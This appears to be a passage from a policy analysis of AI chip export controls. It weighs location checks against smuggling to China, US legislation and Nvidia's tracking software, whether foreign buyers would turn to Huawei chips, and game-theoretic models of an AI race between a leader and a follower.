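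The stockpile equals two-thirds of the computing power Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. If Beijing is willing to leave that much unused, perhaps to protect demand for domestic chips, it could also replace a good deal of smuggled compute by allowing those chips to be used. Ping checks would be of little use here even if the chips were unlicensed, because chips in a warehouse do not respond to pings, and central Hong Kong is so close to Shenzhen that round-trip times would differ by a fraction of a millisecond.

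Chinese developers can also use Western chips without importing them. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, mentions reports that they were doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Location checks cannot detect this, because the chips never leave the data centre.

In November 2026 BIS issued rules to close this route. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Licensing lets officials ask who will use the chips, which a ping cannot show. It does less about chips already in these countries, and a developer could look for a data centre in a country outside the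 list. Nvidia says it is applying the rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer basis in law.

### How much compute the checks would deny China

Let *S* be the computing power that smugglers would bring into China in a year without the checks, *q* the fraction of it that the checks stop, and *T* China's total new supply from every route. Then:

share of supply lost = *qS* ÷ *T*

A rough calculation for 2026 needs four inputs:

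- *Domestic chips.* All Chinese designers together produce about 1.1 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimates.
- *Licensed imports.* Five companies receive 10,000 H200s each, and the Hong Kong stockpile stays where it is.
- *Rented chips.* Chinese developers gain access to another 300,000 H100e abroad. This is a guess.
- *Smuggled chips.* Smugglers keep to the average pace of 2024 and 2025, or 225,000 chips a year. At an average of 1.5 H100e each, to allow for some chips newer than the H100, that is about 340,000 H100e.

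| New supply, H100e | 2026 | Domestic output doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1,100,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Licensed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rented | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Smuggled | 340,000 | 340,000 |
| Total | 1,790,000 | 2,890,000 |
| Loss if checks stop a quarter of smuggling | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Loss if they stop half | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Loss if they stop three-quarters | 14.2% | 8.8% |

If the checks stop half of the smuggling, China loses 170,000 H100e, or nearly a tenth of its new compute in 2026. Its own factories would need about eight weeks to make that many. Once domestic output doubles, the same loss equals about 6 per cent of supply and four weeks of production. The checks then matter less, but the share of supply they remove falls by less than half because supply from other routes has not grown.

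In its baseline scenario, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make only slightly more compute in 2028 than in 2026. Output would double by then only if Huawei also kept making large numbers of chips with slower memory.

The amount of smuggling matters as much as domestic growth. Stopping half of the smuggling in 2026 would cut China's supply by 16 per cent if smugglers brought in twice as much, and by 5 per cent if they brought in half as much.

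China could also adapt. If developers replaced half of their lost smuggled chips by renting more abroad, the net loss would fall from 9.5 to under 5 per cent. Location checks therefore work better alongside effective rules on remote access. Beijing could also let the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, which would provide three and a half times the 170,000 H100e lost. Smugglers could switch from finished chips to high-bandwidth memory, which has no processor to respond to a location check. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled memory already supports about 160,000 H100e of Huawei's output in 2026, nearly as much as the checks would stop in this example.

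### Why the loss may matter more for training

The calculation treats an H100e from Huawei as equal to one from Nvidia, which is reasonable for some uses but overstates Huawei's capacity for training. About 380,000 H100e of Huawei's output is the 950PR, which has slower memory and is poorly suited to training. Ascend chips that can train a large model reach 18 to 34 per cent of their rated speed, against about 40 per cent for Nvidia's chips.

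Leaving out the 950PR reduces domestic supply for 2026 to about 720,000 H100e. At 18 per cent utilisation, these chips do the work of 324,000 H100s:

720,000 × (18 ÷ 40) = 324,000

China's new training capacity is about 1.01 million H100e when the licensed, rented and smuggled chips are included. Losing 170,000 H100e would reduce that capacity by 17 per cent, almost twice the share in the simpler calculation, and domestic factories would need half a year to replace the loss. The reduction would be 13 per cent with Ascends at 34 per cent utilisation, and between 9 and 13 per cent if domestic output doubled with the same mix of chips.

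These figures assume that other Chinese designers' chips train as well as Ascends and that Chinese developers can train on everything they smuggle or rent. A developer that obtains small batches from different dealers may struggle to build a large cluster. But 170,000 H100e in one place could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Stopping a few large shipments could therefore delay a leading Chinese model more than stopping the same number of chips spread across hundreds of small shipments.

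Huawei's software is likely to improve, which would reduce this advantage. The advantage would also shrink if Chinese developers shifted spending from training models to running them, where Ascends compare better with Nvidia's chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes his version as requiring high-performance AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

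The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its main provision would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to make exporters secure covered chips with a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are already feasible when the bill becomes law.

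Newsroom America lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a ping for that mechanism, and Rehman points out that Commerce would choose among them. If Commerce accepted attestations, the law would add little against shell companies that already lie to their suppliers. Rehman also objects to the text's "periodic" audits, because inspectors would need to arrive at random or on very short notice to stop a company from hiding what it had done. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because a buyer who knows the date of a visit could borrow chips for the day.

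The text quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A smuggled chip could therefore keep running after officials found out about it.

By mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. The R Street Institute complained in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route was hindering debate. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he agreed to attach three export-control bills.

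The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, though Faisal gives more attention to the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text will very likely become law.

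If the March deadline stands, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the checks. That is realistic, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could put in place in about a year. But the requirement's first full year would then be 2028, when China's domestic output may be closer to the doubled figure than to the 2026 figure.

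### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has moved sooner, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. This free software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

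An earlier step, limited to South-East Asia, required cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In 2025 Nvidia had accepted tracking software only if it was optional and user-controlled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg described the new policy as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

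Congressional pressure probably explains much of the timing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours the day after the announcement. They were investigating national security concerns about Nvidia's business, including its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In his written statement to the Senate on 3 December, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators also want to know what the government did, and their committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

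Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia made its announcement. That is less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects the company to ship in 2026, though the new requirement should increase coverage. The requirement will work best against a cloud company that has real data centres and wants to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that plans to relabel its chips and disappear can avoid the requirement by claiming to be some other kind of customer, unless Nvidia or its distributors check.

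## Whether buyers in other countries would switch to Huawei

A cloud company that dislikes Nvidia's tracking software can accept it, rent computing power from someone else or buy other chips. Critics of governing only Western-designed chips expect many such companies to buy from Huawei. At least two governments considered buying Huawei chips in 2026, but neither is known to have been reacting to a feature in an American chip, and apparently no sale had been confirmed by early December.

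### The condition for substitution

A buyer switches when governance takes away more value than the Western chip's advantage is worth. Let *w* be the work a buyer gets per dollar from the Western chip, *h* the work per dollar from Huawei's, and *d* the fraction of the Western chip's value that governance removes. That fraction covers any loss of speed, the cost of compliance, and whatever the buyer knocks off for mistrust. Huawei's chip becomes the better choice when:

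*w*(1 − *d*) < *h*, which is the same as *d* > 1 − *h*/*w*

Huawei must also have chips to sell.

Epoch AI gives figures for both chips. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and performs 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, or 0.34 trillion operations a second per dollar. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 2 petaflops. It has no authoritative price, but if it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides 0.10 trillion operations a second per dollar. For work that depends on arithmetic, such as training, the threshold is:

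1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.70

Governance would have to destroy about 70 per cent of the B300's value to make a buyer switch to Huawei. But generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, and the B300 and the Huawei chip both provide about 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. On that measure alone, even a slight loss of value would make a buyer switch.

Both results depend heavily on the assumed price of the Ascend.

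| Price of a 950DT | Loss needed, arithmetic | Loss needed, memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 41% | None, as Huawei already offers twice as much per dollar |
| $20,000 | 70% | About zero |
| $30,000 | 80% | 33% |

The low price could be right, since Huawei's forecast revenue for 2026 works out at about $8,000 per chip, though half of those chips are the 950PR, which has cheaper memory. But if only specifications and price mattered, foreign companies that run models would already be trying to buy Ascends in large numbers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to be larger than the difference in specifications, because its software is more mature and uses more of the chip's capacity.

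Cunningham's estimate that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in training, and three to five in running models, allows for some of this. If an Ascend costs half as much as a GB300, governance would have to remove 75 to 80 per cent of the Nvidia chip's value for training, or 33 to 60 per cent for running models, before the Ascend became the better buy. The threshold for running models is still well above zero, though it might be lower for a buyer with good engineers and a model that suits the Ascend.

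Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, will probably raise the threshold again. It has 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so a $20,000 950DT would offer more bandwidth per dollar only if Rubin cost more than about $110,000.

A location check in software would slow a chip by far less than a third, so most of the loss would have to come from mistrust, which varies greatly between buyers. A company that rents out GPUs loses little if American officials know the address of its data centre. A defence ministry might reject a chip if it saw any chance that Washington could switch it off, even if the law requiring the check forbade that. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about backdoors, which may encourage such fears in other countries.

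### The legal risk of using Ascends abroad

Buying from Huawei carries its own legal risk, because the United States maintains that using an Ascend chip anywhere in the world may break American law. Under BIS's 2025 guidance, anyone who knowingly buys, installs or services one could be violating General Prohibition 10.

Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that Washington is using its guidance to regulate a transaction between two other countries, and that no government has yet tested its authority by openly refusing to comply. The US guidance came out before Huawei's 950 chip, but its general warning about advanced chips from Chinese companies would probably cover the 950 too.

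Washington would find it hard to punish a foreign government but easier to act against the companies that install and run Huawei's chips. The threat is most serious for companies that also depend on American technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reported projections that nearly half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity in 2027 would be designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. For a Malaysian operator, a few thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips would not nearly make up for losing access to Nvidia.

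If *r* is the fraction of the Ascend's value that a buyer writes off for legal risk, the condition becomes:

*w*(1 − *d*) < *h*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a buyer cares only about memory bandwidth and finds the two chips equally good value. If the legal risk lowers the Ascend's value by 30 per cent, governance must lower the Nvidia chip's value by more than 30 per cent before the buyer switches. The American warning therefore offsets some of the mistrust that governance features create, at least among buyers who take the warning seriously. But it could also add to that mistrust, because a government that resents American control over its Nvidia chips may also resent being told that it can't buy Huawei's.

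### Malaysia

Malaysia has come closest to choosing Huawei for a national project. In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards Huawei's hardware for a sovereign AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The programme aims to give the country more control over national data. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that state-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the programme. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones.

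Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the chips BIS had named. Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had not announced a decision on a supplier. The government does not seem to have announced one since.

The government's motives are also uncertain. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the government regards the choice as purely commercial. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also said that Malaysia does not want merely to consume technology that other countries develop. A desire for independence might make Malaysia wary of American tracking, but it could have led the government to Huawei even if nobody had proposed tracking chips.

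Even a large order would be a small share of world output. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on 910Cs at $10,000 each, it would get about 49,000 chips, or 38,000 H100e. That is a little over 4 per cent of Huawei's expected output in 2026 and about a thousandth of Western output. The real order would be smaller, because the budget also has to pay for the rest of the project. Huawei could also have trouble supplying the chips, because Epoch AI expects the foreign memory it stockpiled for the 910C to run out in 2026.

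### Egypt

*Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) describes Huawei's bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government within twelve months. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run the models. The data centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*. Buyers with such uses have the strongest reasons to worry about foreign control of their hardware.

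If all 2,008 chips in Huawei's bid to build AI data centres in Egypt were 950DTs, they would match the 4-bit speed of about 300 B300s. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the State Department was nevertheless assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) attributes the American reaction to the precedent a completed sale would set, since it would show that Huawei could find foreign customers and deliver to them.

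China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. The American side seems to have won the big technology deal (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*), although it may not cover the same data centres as the Chinese bid. Huawei therefore probably lost in Egypt. The case also shows that Washington can respond to a Chinese bid with a better offer, which is easier for a contract of 2,000 chips than for one of 200,000.

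### Latin America and the Gulf

Huawei's plans in Latin America are less advanced. In June 2026 Mark Chen, the head of its cloud business there, confirmed that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports that Chen gave no timetable and said the 950 family was still at an early stage of deployment in China.

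Under this plan, Huawei would keep the chips and rent out their computing power. Customers would not have to build a data centre or learn to maintain Ascends, so more of them might try the chips. They could also leave more easily. Renting might not remove the legal risk, because the American prohibition covers using the chips as well as buying them.

Huawei has no known sales of its Ascend chips in the Gulf. Pixel Magazine reports that the company spent more than a year trying and failing to sell them to customers there and in South-East Asia. No American law required governance features at the time, so these failures are weak evidence of how customers would respond to one. But they suggest that Huawei starts from a weak position, whether because of its chips' performance, its limited supply or American pressure.

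Limited supply may keep buyers in other countries from switching to Huawei for now. Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has shelved its global rollout, according to Shilov. While its output is this limited, each Ascend chip sold to Malaysia leaves one fewer for Chinese companies. The sale would move ungoverned computing power abroad without increasing the total, and Nvidia could probably find other buyers for the chips it would have sold to Malaysia. Coverage share would hardly change at first, but it would fall later if foreign orders helped Huawei finance more production or improve its software.

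### Buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips

In November 2026 some buyers in South-East Asia lost all access to Nvidia's chips, at least temporarily. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

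The halt followed BIS's new licence requirement for those countries, which took effect on 19 November. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a conditional 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way.

In the condition above, refusing to supply a buyer is like setting *d* to 1. The Western chip is worth nothing to a customer who cannot get it, so even a much weaker Ascend becomes attractive. A location check that reduces a chip's value by 2 per cent has a far smaller effect. A buyer who turned to Huawei because of the halt would be responding to export policy, and counting the sale as substitution would overstate the sales lost to governance features.

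Neither the halt nor Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence can have started Malaysia's talks with Huawei, because both came later. Malaysia was considering Ascends in early September, more than two months before the licence rule and the halt, and Nvidia announced its requirement only at the end of November. Malaysian officials might still have expected tougher American controls of some kind.

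No buyer with permission to import Nvidia's chips and the willingness to pay for them is known to have chosen Huawei's Ascends because the Nvidia chips came with tracking. Such a case would be clear evidence of substitution. Cases could still appear, because the tracking requirement is new and large data-centre contracts take months to negotiate.

CSIS warned of the danger of refusing supply in its assessment of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier could each import only the equivalent of 49,901 H100 chips through 2027, with separate allowances for small purchases and approved companies. CSIS expected these countries to seek promotion to the top tier first, but warned that they might later move away from American control, towards China or a modest set of their own technologies. It thought Malaysia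 would suffer most.

Malaysia's interest in Huawei fits that warning, but the Diffusion Rule is unlikely to be the direct cause. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The caps may still have made Malaysian officials less willing to rely on American suppliers.

The 2026 rule leaves buyers an alternative to Huawei. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule exempts transactions with qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore still install advanced chips in Malaysia and rent them to local customers. This would satisfy many businesses, but not a government that wants its own hardware for sensitive data.

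### Selling verified chips to more countries

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would let Washington approve more chip sales abroad. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it also promised to promote the use of American technology worldwide. That promise is hard to keep alongside strict controls if officials cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers.

For a buyer who needs a licence, the value of the Western chip also depends on *p*, the chance of getting one:

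expected value = *pw*(1 − *d*)

Suppose officials approve 50 per cent of the applications from a country when they cannot check where the chips go, and 80 per cent when the chips have location checks. Suppose also that buyers value a tracked chip at 10 per cent less than an untracked one.

| Buyer | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a licence | 0.50*w* | 0.80 × 0.90*w* = 0.72*w* |
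| Can already buy freely | 1.00*w* | 0.90*w* |

The percentages are invented, but Malaysian cloud companies have moved from the second row to the first. Until 19 November they could buy freely, so tracking could only make the chips less attractive. Now that they need a licence, they may find tracking worthwhile if Washington approves more applications in return. If BIS required checks and still refused half of the applicants, the expected value would fall to 0.45*w*, and the buyer would be worse off than without the checks.

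The Diffusion Rule contained a bargain of this kind, though its conditions covered data-centre security and supply chains rather than chip features. If a company from a middle-tier country met them, it could deploy up to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary cap for its whole country. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to qualify and would welcome the clearer rules. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many companies would have accepted its terms.

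Actual sales in the Gulf are better evidence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted these conditions to get the chips. To match the 4-bit speed of those 70,000 chips, Huawei would need about 470,000 950DTs, nearly 50% more than Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

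The Gulf sales show that large buyers will tolerate monitoring in return for access to the best chips. But diplomacy and investment deals also mattered, so checks inside the chip may not have been what persuaded Washington to approve the exports. G42 and Humain were also unusual customers, because each was ordering far more chips than Huawei could have supplied. A buyer who wants 2,000 chips for running models has more choice.

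### Satellite exports after 1999

American satellite makers lost a large part of their market after the United States tightened its export rules in 1999. The Commerce Department had licensed exports of commercial communications satellites, but after two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, Congress moved satellites to the State Department's munitions list. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern that list, covered satellite parts as well as complete satellites. Even buyers in allied countries faced more paperwork and longer waits.

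One widely quoted estimate puts the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent by the mid-2000s. Another puts it at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so the result depends heavily on which years an analyst compares and whether they count orders, launches or revenue.

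European manufacturers took much of the business. The Franco-Italian company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Flynn, of the trade association ITI, predicts something similar for "tracking-free" Chinese AI chips. Thales gave up the product after American officials found that some of its parts were subject to ITAR.

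Analysts disagree about how much of US satellite makers' lost market share the rules caused, because other factors may also have contributed. Orders fell sharply after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. Large American constellations such as Iridium had raised the US share in the late 1990s, European governments had spent decades building up their own manufacturers, and Boeing had technical problems with some of its satellites.

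In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was a small part of the industry's total revenue, much of which came from government work. The companies had an incentive to blame regulation, but they may also have missed some losses, because they wouldn't hear from foreign buyers who avoided American suppliers from the start.

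Even if the rules caused most of the decline, the comparison with AI chips is imperfect. The satellite controls imposed delays and the risk of refusal, so they resemble the November 2026 licence rule more than a location check. European companies also offered satellites about as good as the American ones and had the capacity to build them. In the terms used above, *h* was close to *w*, so a modest burden was enough to make a buyer switch. Huawei is far from that position in chips for training. It is closer in chips for running models, where American companies would be more likely to lose buyers if Huawei had enough chips to export.

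## Whether governing only Western chips handicaps the West in a race with China

Governing only Western chips might hurt the countries that do it, even if no buyer switches to Huawei. Critics fear that it would slow Western developers, who use the governed chips, and let China catch up. They often treat two separate problems as one. A governance feature may make a chip slower, more expensive, less secure or later to market, whatever the chip is used for. The rule that the feature enforces, such as a cap or pause on training, may hold developers back even if the feature has none of these drawbacks.

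### What the feature costs in speed, money and time

A location check in software barely slows a chip, because the chip only has to sign a short message occasionally. The circuits for more ambitious features are small. Petrie's licensing blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ma and Forzani estimate that their throttles, which slow a chip by restricting its memory system, need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Those flip-flops would use a few hundred thousand transistors on a chip that has 54 billion.

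The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee could slow a chip more, because a separate processor checks everything that enters or leaves the chip. Ansari found no published estimate of how much these checks would slow it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which fears that even slight slowdowns matter at scale, gives no figures either. If every chip in a cluster slows uniformly by 2 per cent, the cluster slows by 2 per cent whatever its size. The loss is larger if chips slow down at different moments, because chips training one model have to wait for the slowest.

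Suppose the features wasted 10 per cent of every Western chip's performance, which is probably pessimistic for everything except the guarantee processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026:

26.1 × 0.9 ≈ 23.5

A 10 per cent loss would lower the ratio from about 26 to 1 to about 23.5 to 1. The features would have to waste 62 per cent to bring it down to 10 to 1. But at $40,000 a chip, a tenth of Nvidia's output for the year is worth about $24 billion, so the industry has good reason to resist an inefficient design even if the race hardly changes.

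The ratio makes the loss look smaller than it is, because the best Chinese models trail by only months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute that developers put into it. If developers keep only a fraction *f* of their compute, the period lasts *T* months:

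2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1) ÷ √*f*

Halving the compute lengthens the period to 22.1 months. Losing 10 per cent of the compute lengthens it by only 0.6 months, to 18.6. That delay would use up a tenth of a six-month lead or a fifth of a three-month one. Gan's inputs describe an illustrative scenario, but in general developers can lose a tenth of their compute without losing a tenth of their progress.

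Engineering delays could handicap the West more than the governance circuits themselves. Nvidia's Rubin is about 2.6 times as fast as the B300. If work on a governance feature delayed Rubin by three months, and Nvidia sold the same number of B300s in the meantime, it would ship about 15 per cent less computing power over what would otherwise have been a full year of Rubin sales. A law could avoid most of this loss by letting designers add the feature to the next generation of chips after it is ready, which would delay the feature instead of the chips.

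### A weakness that only one side would carry

The security risk is harder to estimate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that a hostile state could exploit a feature that can disable chips, and Nvidia objected to such features in August 2025. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, an MLex report (2025), notes that Nvidia's statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator, so the company was reassuring customers as well as objecting to American proposals.

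The danger is greatest for features that can slow or stop a chip, which Huawei's chips would not have if only Western chips were governed. Under the RAND proposal, a chip whose licence lapsed would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. If an attacker could make every licence lapse, Nvidia's entire output for 2026 would provide about 230,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what Huawei's would provide. An attack that triggered Ma and Forzani's throttles could cut performance on some work by 80 per cent, reducing Nvidia's advantage on that work to about 5 to 1. In their simulations, throttled chips slowed to the lower speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

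How quickly such an attack works depends on the design. Someone who stole the key for signing licences could use it to free chips from their limits but not to stop them. To stop them, the attacker would have to block new licences, perhaps by disabling the licensing authority's servers, and wait for existing allowances to run out. Three-month allowances would give the authority time to recover. By contrast, a forged signal to a remotely triggered throttle would take effect at once. A location check that cannot slow the chip would mainly give an attacker information about where chips are.

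Ansari thinks the most serious threat from a state is a backdoor planted during design, packaging or fabrication, because it would spread through a whole production run. A spy could put one in an ordinary chip too, but a circuit built to halt the chip would make the job easier. If someone later breaks the chip's cryptographic method, owners cannot replace the circuits fixed in silicon, so the only complete repair may be a new chip. Publishing the design for outside inspection would help, as would exempting chips used in hospitals and weapons systems, because those chips do not train frontier models.

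### What the rule could cost

A cap on training compute could prevent Western companies from using their larger supply of chips to train larger models than Chinese developers. If Western governments limited each training run to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a Chinese developer could match that with about 290,000 H100e, a third of Huawei's output for 2026, running for 100 days at good utilisation. Western companies would still have far more compute for experiments and for serving users.

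Such fears are common in American politics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", as *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes, and the plan called for removing barriers to innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this reasoning, says its central assumption is that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure.

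These arguments are about rules in general, but they also apply to on-chip features, because a strict rule would be easier to impose if every chip already had the feature. A government that now needs years to build an enforcement system might then only need to issue an order. Critics who expect governments to regulate badly can therefore reasonably oppose the feature, even if it is cheap and secure.

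How long a leader could afford to stop depends on how its rival makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances through its own research at speed *a* and also learns from the leader, closing a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after:

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead as long as it does at least as much research as the follower does on its own, though its lead will shrink. In the example, that takes less than 2 per cent of the compute the leader would use for research at full speed.

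A rule's effect depends on its design as well as its strictness. In Gan's simulation of a race between the two countries, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. A monthly ceiling on risk raises it to 97 per cent, and making researchers work with older models raises it to 87 per cent. These last two rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, which lets the less careful follower catch up when the technology is most dangerous.

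The result depends on assuming that the danger ends once either country finishes. If the follower's programme continues to create risk, the race carries a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe and neither rule makes it worse, but the pause reduces it only to 94 per cent. All these probabilities are based on a 75 per cent chance that full-speed development by one country ends in catastrophe, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting outcomes.

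### How a leader trades its lead for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simpler model of the same problem. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

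Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader when:

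*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the follower from competing. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (*Δ*/*e*), or full precautions if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

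Suppose a governance feature reduces the lead from 0.3 to 0.25. The leader still wins, but it lowers its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. A leader that started 0.6 ahead would take full precautions with or without the feature. In this model, then, a small handicap makes a leader less cautious unless its remaining lead is still large enough for full precautions.

A rule that binds only the leader can reduce the risk of disaster but cause the leader to lose the race. If a government forces a leader with a lead of 0.3 to take full precautions, the follower can win with safety just below 0.7, which it prefers to the 0.5 it would get by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster falls from 40 to 30 per cent, but the follower now gets the AI, and the leader's expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.35. If the lead were 0.6, the follower would get only 0.4 by cutting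 safety enough to win, so it would stay out and the leader would win safely.

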